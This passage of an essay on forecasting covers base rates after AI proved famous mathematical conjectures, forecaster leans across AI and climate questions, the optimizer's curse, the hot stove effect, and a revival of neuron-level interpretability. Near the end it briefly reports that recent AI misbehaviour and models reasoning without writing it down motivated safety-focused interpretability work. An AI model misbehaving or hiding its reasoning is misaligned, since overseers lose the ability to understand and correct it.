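Mayland's 2% forecast could therefore score almost perfectly for a period in which AI solved two of the problems. Reading the LEAP medians as predictions of AI's capabilities would have misrepresented any forecaster who was thinking about the prize rules instead.

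### When a base rate stops applying

A base rate is useful as long as the process that produced the past cases stays much the same. In 2004, similar organisations with similar incentives were still planning British railways, so past overruns were a fair guide to new ones. For the Millennium problems, a small number of mathematicians, each working on a problem for years, produced one solution in 25 years. That rate per calendar year is a fair guide only if the amount and quality of effort stay about the same. They don't when a company can put thousands of capable AI agents on all six remaining problems in one week, even if the problems are as hard as ever.

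It is much easier to tell afterwards whether a new technology has made the old record irrelevant. People have often said that one would, and they have often been wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They had built some of the best programs of the time, but someone who trusted them over the record would have been wrong by decades. Insiders' claims also have a base rate of being right, so Mayland was right to ask how much weight Hassabis's claim deserved.

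One way to avoid choosing between the record and the claim is to give each a probability. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster is 80% sure that the old pattern will continue, in which case she gives AI a 4% chance of solving a prize problem by 2030. She gives a 20% chance to a new pattern in which AI becomes a powerful mathematician, and there she puts the chance at 70%. Her overall forecast is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 70% = 17%

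She also writes down what she would expect to see first. She gives AI a 50% chance of settling a well-known lesser problem within a year if the new pattern holds, but only a 5% chance if the old one does. If it happens, the odds of the new pattern rise tenfold, from 1:4 to 10:4, or a probability of 71%. Her forecast should then rise to about 51%. The numbers are invented, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain the event away.

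In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem in geometry. Navier–Stokes followed in September, and in October the company released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. It moved to 2035 by November, which was still much too late. Mowshowitz adds that many people on the site don't keep their predictions up to date, so the estimate probably lagged behind what they believed. Anyone using a published forecast in a fast-moving field should check when forecasters last revised it.

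The superforecasters' 10% is easier to defend. OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis in September, which was a reason to think it would stay unsolved for a few more months. But the failure was evidence about one system at one time, and Alpöge was guiding a different model himself.

Rumours would also have helped forecasters. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was not considering why someone was asking. People rarely ask for the odds of a specific breakthrough in a specific 40-day period unless they have heard a rumour about it.

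After a surprise like this, people can also keep the old base rate by reclassifying the case. Häggström quotes the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may simply have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, granted this, but answered that other things people assume are hard, such as finding much more efficient AI algorithms, may then be easier than expected too. Before the proof, nearly everyone would have called the hypothesis a typical extremely hard problem. If it turns out to have been easy, people are worse at recognising extremely hard problems than they thought, and they should change their forecasts for the other problems they put in that class.

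### How far to move after a surprise

A forecaster who has just seen a base rate fail may put too little weight on the next one. P versus NP is a likely example. It is another Millennium problem, and it asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week after the Riemann proof, the price on a real-money prediction market implied that the chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50%.

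Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought the earlier 5% had been too low and had no strong view of the new price. He was more confident about other dates, considering the 16% market price for a verified answer within 37 days too high, while the prices for 2029 and later seemed to him too low. If he is right, traders had put too much of their probability on the near term rather than simply becoming too hopeful.

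A large jump in a forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the chance of P versus NP being solved from 5% to 50%, then traders can't consistently have given the Riemann proof more than a 10% chance of coming first. At 11%, that route alone would have made the earlier chance for P versus NP 5.5%. Prediction markets had in fact given the Riemann proof low odds, so the jump could be a reasonable response to something traders hadn't expected.

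We can't tell from one contract whether a jump in price was justified or a panic, but we can check how often such jumps happen across many contracts. If prices are accurate, at most one in ten contracts that start at 5% should ever reach 50%, because half of those that reach 50% should pay out, and only 5% of all the contracts should. If 20% of them reached 50%, either traders would be overreacting or the original prices would have been too low.

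Experts on the P versus NP problem don't agree either. In November 2026, after a run of AI results in their field, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof was not far off. In December, his colleague Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." Both expect that P and NP are different, and both know about the same recent results. Aaronson gives more weight to AI's successes on other famous problems, and Fortnow to the lack of any good approach to this one.

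Fortnow treats P versus NP as a separate case because a system that is very good at applying known methods might get stuck on it. Since the 1970s, theorists have proved that several broad families of methods can't settle the problem. But Aaronson knows these obstacles at least as well as the traders do, having discovered one of them with Avi Wigderson in 2008, and he changed his mind anyway. He gave no date, though, so sharing his view gives no particular reason to expect a proof within 13 months.

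## Whether forecasters lean the same way on every subject

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem years earlier than most forecasters had expected. This justifies raising their forecasts on other subjects only if they are generally pessimistic, in which case they should also underestimate progress in clean energy, medicine and other fields. To test this, researchers need the same people's forecasts on several unrelated subjects, and the outcomes.

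### Too low on AI, too high on green hydrogen

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes close to testing whether forecasters lean the same way on every subject. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results.

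| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the chances they gave to AI doing at least this well, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. Forecasters with no lean would be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, so their figures would average around 50% over many questions. The Olympiad question exaggerates the error a little, because it could be settled this early only if AI won. Without it, the averages are still only 12% and 30%. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the four errors are closer to one big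 error than to four independent ones.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

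The superforecasters' forecasts were too low on AI and too high on hydrogen, so a general tendency to expect too little can't explain both errors. The difference between the superforecasters and the experts was more consistent. The experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps people tend to enter fields they expect to advance. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

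Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and the algorithms do well on those. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

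### People who worry about everything

The tournament's best evidence for a general disposition comes from its long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that estimates of different risks were highly correlated. People who thought AI more dangerous also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

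Temperament could produce this pattern, but so could a shared belief. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has a reason to worry about all three dangers. People also use small numbers differently, so one person may write 1% for a risk that another, equally worried, would put at 0.01%. The forecasters may have failed to agree only because nobody had strong enough evidence in 2022 to settle the question.

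Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk, so it doesn't help to choose between the sides. Those who were best at forecasting benchmarks and hydrogen prices were about as worried about catastrophe as the others. The two sides may still differ in how well they judge catastrophe, because scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

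More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Expecting change and expecting good

Calling the superforecasters pessimists about AI assumes that high benchmark scores are good news, and many forecasters doubt that. At the start of 2025, the organisation AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress over the coming year, and 421 replied. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Many of the respondents, like Jack Clark, expected a great deal of progress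 and feared it. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

LEAP, the panel that gave the Millennium Prize forecasts, linked faster AI progress to a higher risk of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if it progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

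Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and, for simplicity, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall risk of catastrophe is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Then AI improves faster than she expected, and she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%. Her risk becomes

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

She is now more optimistic about what AI will be able to do and more pessimistic about whether people will survive it, though her temperament hasn't changed.

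Faster progress could also bring larger benefits, so a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't have to make a forecaster's overall view of AI worse. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's eighth survey, reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group, although they expected AI to matter slightly less than the experts did.

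### What people who expect fast progress get wrong

The AI Digest respondents expected more from AI than almost anyone else, so general enthusiasm should have made their forecasts too high. They predicted these values for the end of 2025.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
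| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

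Most of the benchmark medians were close, but the FrontierMath median was close partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the very accurate overall median combined errors in opposite directions.

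The respondents' forecasts were much too low for revenue and much too high for public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that models could give novices much help in making such weapons. One such event doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but it is odd that people this worried about AI in the long run underestimated a danger that was a year away.

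People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about equally well.

Epoch AI suspects that respondents did worse on effects in the wider world because they had less good data to extrapolate from. On revenue, for example, the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Better data would therefore have removed only part of the error, since tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion.

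Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Those ranges contained the revenue figure 58% of the time, compared with 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench. So among people who gave ranges, revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low, while forecasts for those two benchmarks were slightly too cautious.

An older set of forecasts had a similar mixture of errors. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that had paid for a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, checked where the true values for 69 questions about AI fell in the ranges the crowd had thought possible. If forecasts have no lean, the true values should fall evenly across those ranges, and over all 69 questions they roughly did. But this was because the crowd's underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

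Some of those questions had little to do with AI progress. One concerned a list of the world's top supercomputers, which scientists use mostly for simulations, not AI. Counts of papers over six months depend on when conferences are held. Most of the answers also came before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the tournament is a poor guide to forecasts made today.

### Too gloomy about democracy

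Political scientists, by contrast, lean pessimistic on their own subject, where change has mostly been for the worse. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, has asked experts for the probability of events such as deadly violence over an election result. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked 69 bad events, with an average of 254 forecasts for each. The experts gave these events an average chance of 45%, but 22% happened, so they underestimated the chance of good outcomes by 23 percentage points.

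The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than saying 50% every time. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, though they still overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. A gloomy disposition could explain some of this, but nearly all the questions were about bad events, so the experts may have overrated the chance of anything dramatic, good or bad. The surveys contained too few neutral or positive events to check, as Little notes.

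These forecasts improved a lot once Little corrected their lean, unlike the bets on personal goals. The correction lowered the average Brier score of individual forecasts from 0.20 to 0.14, and the corrected median of all the experts scored 0.10. It worked because the experts could already tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Little seems to have fitted the correction to the same events used to test it, so it would probably help less with new ones.

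### How forecasters revised

If a lean comes from a fixed trait, people should keep it after seeing their mistakes. Some do, at least for a while. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which both machine learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores. It reports that by the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

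More recently, superforecasters have raised their forecasts more than experts have. LEAP asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. Fifteen percent of participants raised their rating by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

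By spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions. The organisation METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If a majority of the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, superforecasters expected that to happen in 2047 and experts in 2050. (Both groups gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100, so their overall median dates would be several years later.)

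Even these forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the METR record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Other LEAP forecasts have been less accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and the new model solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than it appears from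 the scores.

The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, reviewed such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by October. The heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic.

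Counting the forecasts that AI has already beaten makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. If someone predicts a score of 32% for December, a higher score in March proves the forecast too low. A forecast of 98% could be too high, but nobody will know until December. This bias can't explain an error as large as 32% against 94%, but a fair comparison has to wait until the deadlines pass.

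Todd gives a reason for the misses that involves no bias. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when either trend could be right, but if the faster one continues, every forecast made this way will be too low. Many people who reason like this will then look like pessimists, though they would have looked like optimists if progress had slowed again.

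### Four explanations for the errors

A general tendency toward optimism or pessimism explains little about the direction of these errors, because the same groups erred in both directions. It better explains why some people estimate higher risks than others on every subject, though nobody knows yet whose estimates are closer to the truth.

If forecasters tended to expect little change, that would explain why they underestimated AI benchmark scores and revenue. It can't explain the forecasts for hydrogen, carbon capture or public concern about technology, where people expected far more change than occurred. Plants captured so little carbon dioxide in 2024 that almost any forecast of no change would have been close.

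Missing data probably makes errors larger, and it may be why the AI Digest respondents did worse on revenue than on most benchmarks. But it doesn't explain why they guessed too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

The last explanation is that technology improves faster than people adopt it. Companies can raise a test score by training a better model, whereas cheap hydrogen needs new plants, equipment and buyers. A forecaster who underestimates these obstacles will be too optimistic about hydrogen but could still be too cautious about benchmarks, where few of them apply. This explanation fits more of the results than the others do, including the lack of large effects on GDP. The exception is AI revenue, which depends on people paying for the technology, yet forecasters underestimated it by about half. Selling software to people who already have computers may be easier than building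 hydrogen plants, but this reason was proposed after the fact and should be tested on other products.

Anyone correcting a forecaster's lean should therefore use her recent record on the same kind of question. Raising a superforecaster's hydrogen forecast because her AI forecasts were too low would have made it less accurate. Raising her 2026 AI forecasts by the size of her 2022 error could also overcorrect, since she may already have raised them.

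## How optimism and pessimism distort the choice of research directions

Even a researcher whose forecasts were perfectly accurate would still have to decide what to work on, and the direction most likely to succeed is often the wrong choice. Suppose a funder has £1 million to spend on one of two projects. The first has a 60% chance of a result worth £3 million, and the second has a 5% chance of a result worth £60 million. After subtracting the cost, their expected values are

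0.60 × £3 million − £1 million = £0.8 million

0.05 × £60 million − £1 million = £2 million

The second project is the better choice, even for a funder who fully agrees that it will almost certainly fail.

The answer also depends on what other people are doing. If other labs would solve the second problem 4% of the time without her money, she is paying for one extra percentage point. That is worth £0.6 million, which is less than it costs. The promise of a direction is therefore

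promise = (chance of success with the extra work − chance without it) × value of success − cost

Two people who disagree about whether a research direction is promising may agree on its chance of success. Both would say 5% if asked, but one calls the direction hopeless because it will probably fail, while the other calls it exciting because success would matter so much.

A small error in the probability also does the most harm when the project is a long shot. If the second project's true chance is 1% rather than 5%, it is worth £0.4 million less than it costs. The same four-point error in the first project's chance changes its value by only £0.12 million. It takes a long record of forecasts to find out whether someone's 5% should have been 1%.

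### Why the best-looking direction disappoints

A funder who scores many directions and picks the one with the highest score will usually be disappointed, even if her scores are too low as often as they are too high. The direction she picks is probably good, but she probably overrated it, because overrating a direction makes it more likely to get the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and worked out how large it can be.

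Suppose three research directions are all worthless, and a funder's estimate of each one's value is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest averages about 1.5 with ten worthless directions and 2.5 with a hundred. A funder who picks the highest of ten therefore expects to gain about 1.5 units on average and gains nothing, even though she has no bias toward optimism.

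The effect is weaker when directions differ in true value, because the best one is then often chosen on merit. In Smith and Winkler's simulation of three options whose true values were one unit apart, the decision-maker picked the best option 73% of the time and overestimated the value of her choice by 0.54 units on average. When the options were three units apart, she picked the best one 98% of the time and overestimated by 0.07. The original paper gave the first overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed an error in the simulation.

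As in Eliasson and Fosgerau's example of the planned roads, a funder who checks how her chosen projects turned out will therefore find that her forecasts were too high, and may decide that her staff are optimists. The forecasts for the projects she turned down were probably too low, but she has no results to compare them with.

The remedy is to move every estimate towards the average before choosing:

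corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If all ten directions are worthless, their true values have no variance, so k is zero and the correction removes the illusion. If true values vary as much as the errors do, k is one half. If the true values average zero and both variances are one, the highest of ten estimates averages about 2.2. The corrected figure is 1.1, which is what the funder will get on average. Kahneman and Tversky's editor did something similar when she kept 60% of the difference between her sales forecast and the average. Smith and Winkler describe such corrections as "disciplined skepticism".

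The funder doesn't know the variance of the true values, but she can estimate it. If her scores have a variance of 3, and repeated scoring of the same proposals suggests that errors account for 1 of that, then true differences account for about 2, so k is about two-thirds. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average, the spread and each direction's value together.

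When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction keeps the directions in the same order but changes how much to expect from each, and so whether it is worth funding. The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have an average of zero and a variance of one. A familiar direction scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, so k is 0.8 and the corrected score is 1.2. A strange new idea scores 3 with an error variance of 4, so k is 0.2 and the corrected score is 0.6.

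That judgement of the new idea is fair if the funder can choose only once. If she can pay for a cheap study first, she might reasonably start with the new idea, because it could turn out to be worth far more than 0.6 and she can drop it if it isn't.

### Why pessimistic errors last longer

A funder who overrates a research direction learns of her mistake from the results of the work she pays for, but if she underrates it, she doesn't fund the work that could correct her. Denrell and March described this asymmetry in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

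Suppose 100 researchers each try a direction in which every study gains or loses one unit with equal probability, so that it is worth zero on average. Fifty of them lose on the first study and give up, believing that the direction is worth −1. The other fifty try again. Half of these gain again and put its value at +1, and the other half lose and put it at 0. The average belief is

(50 × (−1) + 25 × 1 + 25 × 0) / 100 = −0.25

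A group of researchers can be too pessimistic about a research direction even when every study is unbiased and everyone averages their own results correctly, because those who get unlucky results stop collecting evidence. Denrell and March argue that this can make people and organisations look averse to risk or change when they are not. New methods are at a further disadvantage because people usually use them badly at first.

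If the 100 researchers pooled their results, they would know the direction was worth about zero. Pooling helps less when a whole field has only one or two early failures as evidence.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a neural network produces its outputs, recently returned to an approach that most of them had given up. A neuron is a small computing unit in the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but a well-known neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

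In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others suggested that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones, which they called superposition. If so, trying to understand a network one neuron at a time is close to hopeless. Two results in 2023 made that approach look worse. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) found that the median neuron in a much smaller model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as more readable features.

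In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. The circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition was the only one of its kind he had seen, and he now thought it showed ordinary generalisation. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but when he retrained the model with standard later improvements to its design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, even the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape found in both cats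 and cars.

More evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of activations in the parts they studied of another Qwen model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

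This looks like the hot stove effect. Most of the field stopped looking because of a few early failures, including Cammarata, who had more experience with neurons than almost anyone. Some people kept looking, though. Tigges and colleagues cite studies of neurons from 2021 onwards, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published months before Cammarata's essay, that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features.

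The early pessimism may also have been partly right at the time. Cammarata credits newer model designs and better tools for much of the improvement, so neurons may have been hard to read in 2020 and become easier since. In that case the mistake was waiting too long to check again. This case also doesn't show that abandoned directions are usually worth reviving, because someone who returns to one and finds it still hopeless is unlikely to write a 26,000-word account of it, as Cammarata did, or to get much attention for it.

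Researchers still dispute how readable the neurons are. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, though that was before the November papers. Cammarata says his 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a plan to test the figure, but inneratom-ai had not done so by late November.

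They did measure how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active part of their model untouched. Counting that part, they kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 8%. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, outsiders don't know whether any of these results hold for the leading companies' private models.

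Other critics mainly dispute how promising the work is. *Media Monitor* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but thought it changed little about the prospects for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both could be right even if nearly every neuron has one describable function, because knowing what each of 286,000 neurons does is far from knowing what they do together.

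The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered a model's behaviour with single neurons about as well as with trained methods. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but using neurons required no labels.

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it now chose problems where it had a comparative advantage and could measure progress. Ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey's reasons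 included recent misbehaviour by AI models, which needs investigating, and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. A researcher could think full understanding has become much more likely and still agree with Lindsey, if they expect it to come too late to help with these problems.

### What trialists and funders expect

Medicine has much larger records of what researchers expected from their own projects. In 2011 Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues examined 359 large cancer trials run by research groups sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. The investigators had consistently expected larger effects than they found, and the effects matched expectations in only 17% of the trials. The overestimates were largest in trials with inconclusive results.

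Overestimating a treatment's effect can make a trial inconclusive, because planners enroll too few patients. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the true effect is half the size they assumed, they need four times as many patients. A trial planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the assumed effect would have only a 29% chance of detecting the real one.

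The effect assumed in a trial's plan isn't always the one the investigators expect. Some choose the smallest effect that would matter to patients, and others choose one that makes the trial small enough to afford, similar to how the planners Flyvbjerg studied chose budgets that would win approval. Optimism about new treatments also has some basis. In a 2012 review, Djulbegovic and colleagues found that slightly more than half of new treatments did better than standard ones in randomised trials, but few did much better.

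Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University asked investigators for probabilities, which avoided the problem of interpreting trial plans. In a study published in 2022, 740 lead investigators forecast whether their own trials would show a positive result, recruit enough patients and finish on time. The forecasts were too high on all three. For positive results the average Brier score was 0.25, the same as the investigators would have got by saying 50% every time. It was 0.38 for recruitment and 0.52 for finishing on time, and 0.52 is about what a forecaster would get by giving a 72% chance to events that never happened.

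The investigators knew something about their treatments. When one trial had a positive result and another didn't, they had put a higher probability on the first about 76% of the time. Lowering their forecasts would therefore have helped, as it did with Little's political scientists. Only about one in six of the investigators contacted replied, and those who didn't may forecast differently.

In 2017 Kimmelman's group also published cancer researchers' forecasts of whether a large project would succeed in repeating other scientists' well-known laboratory studies. On average, the researchers gave each of the project's first attempts a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect, but none of the first five did. If the forecasts had been accurate and the outcomes independent, the chance of five failures would have been 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. Researchers with the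 most expertise on a study's specific topic were less accurate than the others.

These errors could have arisen without wishful thinking. Journals prefer striking results, so the published size of a famous effect tends to be too large, and anyone who doesn't adjust for this will expect too much from a repetition. The researchers may also have underestimated how hard it is to repeat someone else's experiment.

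Open Philanthropy asks staff to write down predictions when they recommend a grant, such as whether an organisation will hire a certain number of people by a certain date. In 2022, Javier Prieto analysed more than 700 of these predictions that had been scored and found them reasonably well calibrated, except that outcomes rated more than 90% likely happened less often than predicted. Their Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50%, so the main weakness was in distinguishing outcomes that would happen from those that wouldn't.

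Questions about hiring are very different from questions about whether a cancer drug works, so these figures don't show that funders are better forecasters than trialists. The predictions also cover only grants that Open Philanthropy made, so good calibration on them can't show whether its staff were too pessimistic about the proposals they rejected, which is the error the hot stove effect would produce. A funder could test for this by funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random.

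### When a field benefits from disagreement

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its effort between two methods. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem, and method A is clearly better. If all ten use it, they have a 60% chance of success. If seven use it, the chance falls only to 55%, because the last few people add little, while the other three have a 20% chance with method B. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

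1 − 0.45 × 0.80 = 64%

The field does better if three people work on method B, even though it is less likely to work. But if all the researchers judge the odds correctly and each chooses the method most likely to work, nobody will work on B. Three researchers who wrongly believed B was the better method would therefore help the field.

Kitcher's own solution relies on scientists' desire for credit and doesn't require anyone to be wrong. If ten people working on A share a 60% chance of success equally, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. If someone working alone on B has an 8% chance, she has a selfish reason to switch, even if she knows that A is the better method. A funder can get the same result by paying three people to work on B.

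Kevin Zollman's 2010 simulations suggest that stubborn opinions can help a scientific community. Simulated scientists repeatedly chose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other, and learned from each other's results. When everyone saw all the results at once, a few unlucky trials could lead the whole community to drop the better treatment, and then nobody tested it again. Communities did better when information spread more slowly, or when members began with strong opinions and took longer to abandon a treatment.

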